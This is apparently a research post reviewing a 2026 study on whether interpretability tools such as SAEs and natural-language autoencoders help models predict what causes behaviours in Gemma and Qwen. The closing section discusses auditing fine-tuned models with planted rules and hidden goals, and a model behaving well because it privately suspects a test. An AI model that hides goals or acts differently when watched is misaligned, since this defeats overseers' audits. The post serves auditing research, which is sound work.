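Researchers don't need to plant a behaviour if they can test the cause of a natural one by experiment. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, most of them from real conversations, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

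In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading original names were the main cause of the error.

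Each experiment provides a claim with a measured answer, such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues asked language models to estimate the probability of 1,294 such claims about Gemma. Some saw only the conversation. Others could also use an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary prose. These are the AUCs:

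| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools did change individual answers. From the published percentages, one can work out roughly how many yes-or-no answers Opus got right only with the NLA, or only without it:

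| Claims | Right only without the NLA | Right only with the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the behaviour (682) | 89 | 20 |
| The edit has little effect (612) | 10 | 51 |
| All | 99 | 71 |

McNemar's statistic for the totals is about 4.6, but this is only weak evidence of harm because several claims can come from one conversation and the counts are approximate. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to answer "no effect", and this shift in threshold explains why the AUC barely changed. Some answers would probably also change if Opus repeated the task without a tool.

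The NLA helped the predictor in one example from earlier runs and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma explained a piece of code incorrectly, and the predictor initially attributed the error to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions pointed to a memorised association instead, and the predictor correctly revised its prediction. In the other, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because the name appeared in the prompt as a default setting. The NLA described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

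The NLA's descriptions usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the true claims checked. Similarly, Pando's logit lens and SAEs reveal little about which inputs matter.

### For and against planted behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with successful audits of fine-tuned models. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is not in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and nothing there marks it as the cause. This is a good reason to doubt that success on planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones. But the difference is smaller than this contrast suggests, because SAEs also failed on Pando's planted rules and gave little benefit in AuditBench.

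Zhong and colleagues defend planted rules as an easy test, arguing that a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real audit. If they are right, failures are more informative than successes. The retrained Pando models weaken this argument in the case of the logit lens, which may have failed partly because fine-tuning had damaged the models. Before dismissing a tool that fails on one set of planted models, researchers should therefore test it on a less damaged set.

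Prompt edits avoid this damage, but they can test only causes that someone can change in a prompt, so they can't show whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. Also, anyone who can run the edit doesn't need a tool to predict its result. Planted behaviours remain useful for testing tools on hidden goals, because no simple edit can reveal those goals.

Gradient attribution did best on Pando, but Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their test on natural behaviours, which covered only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that intervene on the model because those come close to running the experiment itself. A gradient doesn't change the prompt or the activations, though it does estimate the effect of a small change. Adding RelP to their test would show whether its advantage depends on Pando's neat fields and planted rules.
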